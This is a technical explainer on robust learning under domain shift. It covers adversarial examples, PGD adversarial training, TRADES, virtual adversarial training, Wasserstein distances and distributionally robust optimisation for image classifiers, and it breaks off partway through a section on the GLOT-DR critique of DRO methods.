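# Local and global regularisation in robust learning under domain shift

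## Background: domain shift, adversarial examples and distances between distributions

Robust learning is the branch of machine learning that seeks models that stay accurate when their inputs change. Some changes are tiny and deliberate, as when an attacker alters a photograph by an amount no viewer would notice and causes an image classifier to give the wrong answer. Others replace one kind of data with another, as when a classifier trained on photographs is applied to drawings. Many methods against both kinds of change add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Local regularisation penalises how much the model's output changes within a small neighbourhood of each data point. Global regularisation penalises the difference between whole distributions or batches of data, such as photographs and drawings. Phan, Le and colleagues (2023) use the two terms in roughly this sense in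 *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* and combine both penalties in one method, GLOT-DR.

### What a low average loss promises

A supervised learner receives examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where $x_i$ is an input such as an image and $y_i$ is its correct label. The task is to find a function $f$ that predicts labels from inputs. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each error, and the aim is a small expected loss over the distribution $P$ that produces the data:

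$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Since $P$ is available only through the sample, training minimises the empirical risk $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, which is the average loss over the sample, instead of the expected risk. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) set out the problem in this standard form in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. The generalisation gap is the difference between the expected and the empirical risk.

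For a fixed $f$, the sample average approaches $R_P(f)$ as $n$ grows, provided that the examples are drawn independently from $P$. Training, however, chooses $f$ using that same sample, so practitioners check the result on held-out examples, also from $P$. If the model later meets inputs from another distribution $Q$, neither the training loss nor the held-out accuracy bounds $R_Q(f)$. This difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use is called domain shift. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Domain Generalization* that most learning algorithms rely strongly on the assumption that the two distributions are the same, which is often false in practice.

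*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sea turtles, which are usually photographed in the sea, and tortoises, which are usually photographed on land. Suppose this held without exception in the training data. A rule based on the shape of the shell and a rule based on the background would then both reach zero average loss, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. But the background rule would misclassify every picture of a sea turtle on a beach, while the shell rule would still classify them correctly. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in training but does not determine it.

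Some assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ relate is therefore unavoidable, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2010 impossibility result to that effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that, without data from the new domain, one has to assume that some statistical regularity is invariant across old and new domains, and that algorithms differ in which regularity they assume.

### An imperceptible change and a sketch

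*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a network can be made to misclassify an image by a "hardly perceptible perturbation", found by maximising the network's prediction error. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that the network labels correctly and an altered copy that it mislabels, although the two look identical to the human eye.

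A cheap recipe for such examples came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. One computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel value the direction that raises the loss. One then keeps only the signs and moves each value by the same small amount $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

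A step of $\epsilon=0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change the class that the image classifier GoogLeNet predicted for a photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny perturbations can fool a model because many small effects add up, though others have since proposed rival explanations. Suppose a linear model computes a weighted sum of 150,000 inputs, about as many as in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and every weight has size 0.01. Moving each input by 0.007 in the worst direction changes the sum by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. Moves of the same size with random signs largely cancel and typically change the sum by about 0.03. Deep networks show a similar contrast. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that random noise usually needs a very large variance to fool a network, although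 some tiny perturbation will fool it on virtually any input.

Replacing the photograph of the panda with a pencil sketch of one is an example of domain shift. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches covering the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They ran image searches for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, removed wrong hits by hand and assembled 50 images per class. AlexNet, an early deep network trained on ImageNet photographs, correctly classified 12.04% of the sketches. Guessing would give 0.1%, so some of what the network learned from photographs applied to sketches, but not much.

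That figure is a historical baseline. Later networks do better on sketches, but still worse than on photographs. The evidence comes from PACS, a smaller dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three of these domains and test it on the fourth. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, AlexNet reached 87.7% accuracy on photographs and 54% on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained 97.8% and 79.1% with ordinary training of ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network. VinAI Research's *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* (2023), a summary of the GLOT-DR work, calls sketches the hardest of the four domains because they lack colour and look least like the rest. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's run, however, cartoons were slightly harder, at 78.0%.

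A sketch of a panda differs from a photograph of one in nearly every pixel, but nobody chose the differences to mislead a network, whereas an adversarial copy of the photograph contains tiny changes chosen for that purpose. A domain shift is also a relation between two distributions that exists whatever model one trains, while an adversarial example is an error of a particular model. However, Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network can also fool another network trained on different data.

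### Three learning settings

Settings in robustness research differ in the data available to the learner and the data used for testing. A source domain supplies labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model has to work.

| Setting | Data in training | Data in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | Target domain |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from one or more source domains, nothing from the target | Target domain |
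| Adversarial robustness | Labelled data from one distribution | The same distribution, after an attack has altered each input within a fixed limit |

The first two rows follow Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation*. They note that a few target labels are sometimes available in adaptation, but they concentrate, as most work does, on the case with none. Wang and colleagues use "domain adaptation" more broadly, for the whole problem of performing well on out-of-domain data. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) illustrates generalisation with PACS, the standard example, where a model must perform well on photographs without having trained on any.

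In domain adaptation, the learner has samples from both the source and target domains, so a global penalty can act on the measured distance between them. In domain generalisation, the learner has only source samples, so the penalty can only compare source domains with one another. This relies on the assumption that whatever the source domains share also holds in the target.

In the adversarial setting the distribution of the original images stays the same, and the fixed limit is the perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the largest change that the attacker or the training procedure may make to an input. The usual formal target is a small value of

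$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+r),y\big)\Big],$$

the expected loss when each input $x$ suffers the worst permitted perturbation $r$. Training on perturbed inputs that raise the loss is adversarial training. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated radius.

How much change a radius $\epsilon$ allows depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of $r$. Under the maximum norm, $\epsilon=0.007$ lets every pixel value change by up to 0.007. If all 150,000 values change by the full 0.007, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is about 2.7. The right radius also depends on the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used $\epsilon=0.25$, because the pixels are close to plain black or white and people can still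 read the altered digits. At that radius, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong. The choice of radius matters because the definition assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$, which would be false for a large enough radius.

### Penalties and features

Regularisation means adding a term to the training objective that favours some functions over others:

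$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(f).$$

Here $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. Under domain shift, error on an unseen distribution equals error on the training distribution plus the gap between the two. The learner cannot observe this gap, so the penalty stands in for it. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) warns that minimising training error and the penalty together can raise the training error, and the model may then do worse on both distributions. An older example of a penalty raising training error comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who penalised the absolute size of the first-layer weights of a digit classifier. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data.

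The network $f$ has two parts. The feature extractor $g$ turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the classifier $h$ turns the features into a probability for each class, so that $f(x)=h(g(x))$. A photograph and a sketch of the same panda have very different pixels, but a good extractor could give them similar features. Global penalties therefore usually compare distributions of $g(x)$. CORAL, one of the methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains.

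The split itself does not ensure that features are well behaved. Adversarial examples show that two images which look the same to a person can belong to different classes in the network's representation. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence against using distance between features to measure how similar two images look. Wang and colleagues use "local" and "global" to distinguish small patches from the overall structure of an image, rather than neighbourhoods of data points from whole distributions.

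### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

A penalty on the difference between distributions needs a measure of that difference. The Wasserstein distance, which comes from the theory of optimal transport, is the least average cost of moving the mass of one distribution to turn it into the other. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) introduce it in *Computational Optimal Transport* with an image that goes back to the mathematician Gaspard Monge, in which a worker has to shovel a pile of sand into a new shape with as little effort as possible.

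A plan for the shovelling is a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs the points of two distributions and keeps each distribution unchanged. Let the first distribution put mass $a_i$ on point $x_i$ and the second put mass $b_j$ on point $y_j$. A coupling is then a table of non-negative numbers $P_{ij}$, the mass that goes from $x_i$ to $y_j$, whose rows sum to the $a_i$ and whose columns sum to the $b_j$. With $d$ for the distance between points, the Wasserstein distance of order $p\ge 1$ is

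$$W_p=\Big(\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,d(x_i,y_j)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

A small case can be worked by hand. Put half of the mass at −1 and half at +1, and move both clusters right by 3, to 2 and 4. Let $t$ be the mass that goes from −1 to 2. The row and column sums then fix the rest: $\tfrac12-t$ goes from −1 to 4, another $\tfrac12-t$ from +1 to 2, and $t$ from +1 to 4. The average distance is

$$3t+5(\tfrac12-t)+1(\tfrac12-t)+3t=3,$$

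whatever the value of $t$. So $W_1=3$, and every coupling attains it. For order 2 the distances enter squared, and the sum becomes $9t+25(\tfrac12-t)+(\tfrac12-t)+9t=13-8t$. Its minimum is 9, at $t=\tfrac12$, and the square root gives $W_2=3$ again.

| Pairing | Average distance | Average squared distance | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 and +1 to 4 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| −1 to 4 and +1 to 2 | 3 | 13 | 5 |

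The two pairings have the same value at order 1, but at order 2 the pairing that shifts each cluster as a whole has the lower value. The last column corresponds to the limiting case $W_\infty$, which depends only on the longest move and also equals 3 here.

Peyré and Cuturi stress that the Wasserstein distance stays informative when two distributions do not overlap. Suppose one cluster is a shifted copy of another and the two do not overlap. Their total variation distance is 1 whether the shift is 3 or 300, because total variation ignores how far mass moves. The Wasserstein distance grows from 3 to 300. This makes it a natural choice for distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data.

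The computation used only the positions of the points. Suppose the left cluster holds tortoises and the right one sea turtles, and the labels swap after the move. The distance between the input distributions is still 3, but a classifier that followed the shift perfectly would be wrong on every point. In one of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's seven datasets, Colored MNIST, the domain affects the relation between image and label. In the other six, it probably changes only the images.

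A perturbation radius limits how far each point may move, and a Wasserstein distance measures how far a whole distribution has moved. What does smoothness within that radius of the training points guarantee about inputs elsewhere, and what does a penalty on the difference between distributions add?

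## Local regularisation: smoothing the model around each point

Let $D(p,q)$ measure how far the class probabilities $q$ lie from the class probabilities $p$. Local regularisation adds to the ordinary training loss the penalty

$$\Omega_{\mathrm{loc}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\ D\big(f(x_i),\,f(x_i+r)\big),$$

which is the largest change in output within the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ of a data point, averaged over the points. A close relative is the worst-case loss from the adversarial setting, which takes the largest loss in place of the largest change. This is also an ordinary loss plus a local penalty, because

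$$\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+r),y)=\ell(f(x),y)+\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+r),y)-\ell(f(x),y)\Big],$$

and the bracket cannot be negative, since the maximum also covers $r=0$.

The usual choice for $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when two predictions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a model gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for tortoise and 0.1 for sea turtle, and the worst perturbation within the radius changes this to 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty at this picture is

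$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.365-0.139=0.226$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The predicted class is still tortoise, so the penalty is positive before any perturbation changes the answer. A change to 0.5 and 0.5, where the answer is about to flip, would cost 0.368 nats. The order of the two predictions matters: the divergence from 0.6/0.4 to 0.9/0.1 is 0.311. Phan and colleagues use the average of the two directions, which is 0.269 here.

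Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The main methods, which date from 2015 to 2022, differ in what they maximise and how they approximate the maximum.

### Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built adversarial training on the largest loss. Where Goodfellow and colleagues' recipe takes a single step, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

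$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. Under the maximum norm, $\Pi$ clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with a radius of 0.031 and ten steps of 0.007. A pixel value that starts at 0.500 and rises at every step reaches 0.528 after four steps. The fifth step would raise it to 0.535, but the projection reduces it to 0.531, where it stays.

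After the search, the network takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image with the original label. The search maximises the loss on the true label, so it needs labelled data. The clean image is the centre of the ball, but the objective does not include the model's prediction for it. The search requires repeated gradient computations, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

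Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted attack succeeds. But PGD gives only a lower bound on that loss, because a better search might find a worse perturbation. To see how much PGD misses, they took five test images and started the search from 100,000 random points in the ball around each. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, but the searches' endpoints lay about as far apart as random points in the ball. A single ball therefore contains many separate, about equally harmful perturbations. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated, much worse points may exist, though their restarts found none.

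### TRADES: a separate term for the clean prediction

Robust error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies under some permitted perturbation. Zhang and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f)+R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f).$$

The natural error $R_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

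$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i+r)\big)\Big].$$

Zhang and colleagues write the second term with a general loss such as cross-entropy, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it with the KL divergence. If the clean prediction is the target, cross-entropy and the KL divergence differ only by the entropy of that prediction. This entropy does not depend on the perturbation, so the same perturbation maximises both.

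The two-class case shows why the second term controls the boundary error. Let $f(x)$ be a single score whose sign gives the class. A perturbation $r$ that changes the class makes the product $f(x)f(x+r)$ negative, and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-a)$ is at least 1 for every negative $a$. The largest hinge loss of this product at each point, averaged over all points, is therefore at least the share of points that a perturbation can move across the boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a family of losses and show that it cannot be improved without further assumptions on the data.

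The inner search in TRADES maximises the divergence from the clean prediction and needs no label, which is used only in the ordinary loss. The search cannot start at the clean image, because the divergence has its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before the first step.

When the loss has separate terms for accuracy and smoothness, the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while robust accuracy rose from about 27% to 51%.

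### Virtual adversarial training

A label-free penalty of this kind predates TRADES and came from work on training with few labels. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues proposed it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and developed it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). At each point $x$, they penalise the KL divergence between the model's predictions at $x$ and $x+r$, where $r$ is the perturbation of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$ that maximises this divergence. They call the method virtual because the model's current prediction replaces the true label. They average the penalty over all points, labelled and unlabelled, and add the ordinary loss on the labelled ones.

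Virtual adversarial training uses almost the same formula as TRADES but treats the clean prediction as a constant, so a training step moves the perturbed prediction towards the clean one and never the reverse. In TRADES, the gradient passes through both predictions.

The search also takes much less computation. Close to $x$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 r^{\top}Hr$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives at $r=0$. The worst $r$ of length $\epsilon$ then points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. To find that direction, one starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $H$ and rescales it to length 1. Each such step turns the vector further towards the eigenvector. One never has to compute $H$, because the gradient of the divergence a tiny distance along the vector gives the product. Miyato and colleagues found that one step was enough for good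 results, which kept the computation within three times that of ordinary training.

Random noise is a weak substitute for the search. For a random $r$ of length $\epsilon$, the average penalty is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2$ times the mean eigenvalue of $H$, while for the worst $r$ it is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2$ times the largest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so $H$ has 3,072 eigenvalues. At most nine of them differ from zero, because with ten classes the output has only nine free numbers. To this order of approximation, the average penalty for random noise is therefore at most 9/3,072, or about 0.3%, of the worst-case penalty.

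Miyato and colleagues compared training with random perturbations and with virtual adversarial ones. On MNIST, with 100 labelled digits and the rest unlabelled, the test error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with virtual adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the errors were 18.56% and 14.87%. The labelled, unlabelled and test images in each experiment came from the same dataset, so the gains show that the penalty helps when labels are scarce, but not whether it helps under domain shift.

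When the model's own prediction is wrong, using it as the reference can reinforce the mistake. Suppose the picture to which the model gives probability 0.9 for tortoise actually shows a sea turtle. The perturbation that changes the prediction to 0.6/0.4 lowers the loss on the true label from 2.303 to 0.916, so PGD adversarial training would not favour it. The KL penalty is 0.226 nats whatever the true label is, and reducing it pulls the perturbed prediction back towards the wrong answer.

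### Drawing several perturbations per point

All three methods train on one perturbation of each image at a time, although Mądry and colleagues found many harmful ones in a single ball. Nguyen-Duc, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Particle-based Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization*, replace the single maximum with a distribution over the whole ball, from which they draw several samples. Write $s(x,x')$ for the harm that a perturbed point $x'$ does, such as the KL divergence from the clean prediction. In a general form that Phan and colleagues also use, the density at $x'$ is

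$$q(x'\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\tau\,s(x,x')\big)}{\int_{\|u-x\|\le\epsilon}\exp\big(\tau\,s(x,u)\big)\,du}\qquad\text{for }\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon,$$

and zero outside the ball. The factor $\tau$ sets how strongly the samples concentrate on the most harmful points.

Suppose the harm has two peaks in the ball, of 0.30 and 0.28, on opposite sides of $x$. A gradient search climbs whichever peak is nearer its starting point, and the training step then flattens the output in that direction only. The density at the higher peak is 1.02 times the density at the lower one when $\tau=1$, and about 7.4 times when $\tau=100$. Several samples will therefore usually include both peaks unless $\tau$ is very large, so a single training step can act on both.

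The integral in the denominator is intractable, so Nguyen-Duc and colleagues sample with Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of points jointly. *Adversarial local distribution regularization for knowledge distillation* (Nguyen-Duc, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives the steps. The samples start at random positions in the ball. Each update pulls every sample towards regions of high density and pushes it away from nearby samples, and a projection then returns any sample that has left the ball. With a single sample, there are no others to push it away, and the update reduces to ordinary gradient ascent on the harm. This explains the claim in the 2022 paper that PGD training, TRADES and virtual adversarial training are special cases of the method. According to Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, the three differ in their choice of harm, with PGD training using the loss on the true label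 and the other two using the KL divergence.

Nguyen-Duc and colleagues argued in 2023 that pushing samples apart matters because repeated searches from random starts can end close together. They measured the spread of two to eight samples around three images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Their samples lay further apart than those from repeated runs of BSS, a single-point attack. Three images are weak evidence, and the result fits poorly with the well-separated end points that Mądry and colleagues found with PGD. The push also acted only over very short distances. At the reported kernel width of 0.001, it practically vanishes once two samples are 0.01 apart, while the ball in their main experiments had a radius of 0.3. So much of the extra spread may come from the difference between the two attacks.

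Phan and colleagues give more direct evidence that the number of samples matters. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 or 4,000 labels, using only the local part of their method. The local part beat virtual adversarial training by about 0.5 percentage points with one sample per image, about 1 point with two and about 1.5 with four. More samples also require more gradient computations, so the gain could come from better coverage of the ball, the extra computation, or both.

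### Which points the penalty smooths

| Method | What the inner search looks for | Label needed in the search | Clean prediction in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Highest loss on the true label | Yes | No |
| TRADES | Largest divergence from the clean prediction | No | Yes |
| Virtual adversarial training | Largest divergence, by a second-order approximation | No | Yes, as a constant |
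| Sampling from a local distribution | Several points with high loss or high divergence | Only if the density uses the loss | Only if the density uses the divergence |

In domain adaptation, a method that needs labels for its search can smooth the model only around the source points, while a label-free penalty can also smooth it around the unlabelled target points.

Virtual adversarial training used unlabelled points from the start, and Zhang and colleagues note that the TRADES penalty extends to them directly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* gives one way to do this. The method first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data. That model's predictions on the unlabelled points then serve both as their labels and as the reference that the new model's predictions on perturbed inputs should stay close to, so an error in the ordinary model's predictions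 enters the new model's training twice.

Phan and colleagues sample from balls centred on the original data points, called anchors, in both the source and target domains. Around a source anchor, the sampling density gives more weight to points with a high loss or a large change in output, but around a target anchor it can use only the change in output. Smoothing around target anchors pushes the decision boundary away from the target data, which helps if the classes form separate clusters. In domain generalisation, every anchor is a source point.

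### What a zero penalty guarantees

Suppose that $\Omega_{\mathrm{loc}}(f)$ is exactly zero, with the KL divergence as $D$ and an exact inner maximum. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is, and the divergence is zero only between equal predictions. Hence

$$f(x_i+r)=f(x_i)\quad\text{for every smoothed point }x_i\text{ and every }\|r\|\le\epsilon.$$

The output is constant on each ball. Balls around two points at most $2\epsilon$ apart share a point, so the output is the same on both. The prediction is therefore the same along any chain of smoothed points with gaps of at most $2\epsilon$, including a chain from a labelled point to unlabelled ones. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues compare their method to label propagation, an older technique that passes labels between neighbouring points.

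A classifier can give the same output everywhere and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which the correct class switches after every interval of length $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has zero boundary error because its output never changes, but it is wrong on half of the inputs.

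A low worst-case loss on the true label is a stronger condition, but it requires knowing the label. If the cross-entropy loss stays below $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ throughout the ball, the true class has a probability above one half everywhere in it, so the model classifies every permitted perturbation of that point correctly.

In practice the penalty is small but not zero, and how much a small average guarantees depends on the model's confidence. Take two classes and an average penalty of 0.01 nats. Where the clean prediction is at least 0.9, a change of class adds at least 0.368 nats to the penalty at that point, so such changes can occur at no more than 2.7% of all points. Where the clean prediction is 0.6, a change of class adds only 0.020 nats, so the same average could include changes at nearly half of all points. The measured penalty is also too low whenever the search misses the worst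 perturbation. TRADES has had this sort of measurement problem, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines overestimated robustness and instability in that method.

A zero penalty does not constrain the model's output outside the balls. The earlier clusters at −1 and +1 belong to different classes, and both move right by 3 with their labels. With a radius of 0.4, a zero penalty on the source points makes the output constant from −1.4 to −0.6 and from 0.6 to 1.4. The target points lie at 2 and 4, where the output can still be anything. Smoothing around the target points as well makes the output constant near 2 and near 4, but does not determine which class the model assigns to each cluster. At a radius of 0.5, the balls around +1 and 2 touch. A zero penalty on both domains then forces the model to make the same prediction at 2 as at +1, although the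 points at 2 came from −1 and belong to the other class.

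## Worst-case distributions and when they amount to local smoothing

A local penalty gives every data point the same perturbation radius. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead limits how far the training distribution as a whole may move, and trains against the worst distribution within that limit. Let $\hat P$ put weight $1/n$ on each training example. With the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ as the measure of movement, the problem is

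$$\min_f\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(\hat P,Q)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

A distribution $Q$ that attains the supremum is a worst-case distribution. Changing a label usually has infinite transport cost, so mass can move between inputs but keeps its label. $\epsilon$ now limits the total transport cost over the whole distribution. A ball of this kind contains distributions on inputs that never occurred in training. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) gives this as its advantage over divergences such as KL, which suit cases where the set of possible inputs stays fixed.

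### Four points and a budget of 0.1

Take four training points of equal weight and a budget of 0.1. At order infinity only the longest move counts, so every point may move by at most 0.1, whatever the others do. The worst expected loss is then the average of the worst losses in four separate balls:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(\hat P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(f(x_i+r),y_i).$$

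This is the objective of ordinary adversarial training. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) also treats order infinity as the standard adversarial setting.

At order 1, only the average distance has to stay within 0.1, so the four distances can add up to 0.4, and one point can move by 0.4 if the rest stay put. At order 2, the squared distances can add up to 0.04, so one point can move by only 0.2. In general, at order $p$, a single point out of $n$ can move by $n^{1/p}\epsilon$ if the rest stay put.

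The damage an adversary can do depends on how far each point lies from the nearest misclassified input. Suppose a classifier gets all four points right, and these distances are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60. An adversary maximising errors moves the points with the shortest distances first, and may move only part of a point's weight if the budget runs out.

| Order | Limit on the moves | Weight pushed into error | Remaining accuracy |
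|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Each at most 0.1 | First point | 75% |
| 2 | Squares sum to at most 0.04 | First two points and 37.5% of the third | 40.6% |
| 1 | Distances sum to at most 0.4 | First three points | 25% |

For a given $\epsilon$, the order-1 ball contains the order-2 ball, which contains the order-infinity ball, so the same $\epsilon$ allows a much stronger adversary at a lower order.

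### The dual: one search per point and a common price

Nobody can search all distributions in the ball directly. For finite $p$, a duality theorem turns the problem into a separate search around each training point:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(\hat P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\epsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{x'}\big[\ell(f(x'),y_i)-\gamma\,d(x_i,x')^p\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the penalty for movement. An adversary within the budget incurs an average penalty of at most $\gamma\epsilon^p$, so the expected loss is at most $\gamma\epsilon^p$ plus the expected loss after subtracting the penalty. This penalised loss cannot exceed the value found by the separate searches, so every $\gamma$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The harder half of the theorem is that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case loss. Sinha and colleagues prove this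 for continuous losses and transport costs. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state a version for any measurable loss that is bounded below, which includes a plain count of errors.

The four points illustrate the theorem. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the order is 1 and the budget is 0.1. At a point at distance $d$ from an error, the search finds $\max(1-\gamma d, 0)$. With $\gamma=5$, the four searches give 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Adding $5\times0.1$ gives 0.75, matching the 75% error in the table. With $\gamma=1$ the bound is weaker, at 0.85, and with $\gamma=10$ it is above 1 and therefore useless.

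### Training at a fixed price

The best price depends on the model, which changes at every training step. Sinha and colleagues therefore fix $\gamma$ in advance and give up control over the exact budget. They take a training example, use gradient ascent to find an input $x'$ with a high value of

$$\ell(f(x'),y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2,$$

and then take an ordinary training step on $x'$ with the original label. The penalty on distance takes the place of the projection in PGD.

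The penalty also makes the search easier. In one dimension, if the second derivative of the loss never exceeds $L$, the second derivative of the penalised loss is at most $L-2\gamma$. When $\gamma>L/2$, this bound is negative, so the penalised loss has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. The argument requires a smooth loss, but networks with ReLU activations have kinks. Sinha and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard in general for these networks, and they replace ReLU with a smooth alternative. When $\gamma\le L/2$, the guarantee no longer holds and the method becomes a heuristic like the others.

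With a fixed penalty $\gamma$ on squared distance, points move further where the loss is steeper. Suppose the loss is linear around two points, with slopes 1 and 3, and $\gamma = 2$. Each point moves by its slope divided by $2\gamma$, which gives 0.25 and 0.75. The root mean square of these distances, about 0.56, is the order-2 budget that this penalty implies for this model. Adversarial training with radius 0.56 would instead move both points by 0.56.

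Sinha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 15 search steps per example and a penalty weight at which the penalised loss was single-peaked for 98% of the training points. They set the radius for the other methods to the root-mean-square distance that the search moved the examples. All the methods classified at least 99% of clean test digits correctly. Against PGD attacks, the fixed-penalty method made fewer errors than PGD adversarial training at small radii but more at large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

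With an accurate search, the dual also gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which an attack does not. Sinha and colleagues call this bound a certificate and can compute it for any set of test examples. Extending it from the sample to the underlying distribution requires adding a statistical error term, which they concede may be too large for security-critical use and which they leave out of their plots.

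### How far the "purely local" charge holds

Phan and colleagues criticise existing DRO methods for focusing "purely" on local regularisation, and give two reasons. First, the loss in the DRO problem takes only the perturbed example as its argument, so it cannot compare predictions at the original and perturbed inputs, as TRADES does. Second, it cannot include a term that involves a whole batch of examples.

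The first objection concerns the usual notation more than the method. Birrell and Shen point out that the label can include an unchanged copy of the input. Label changes have infinite cost, so this copy stays fixed while the adversary moves the input, and the loss can compare the two.

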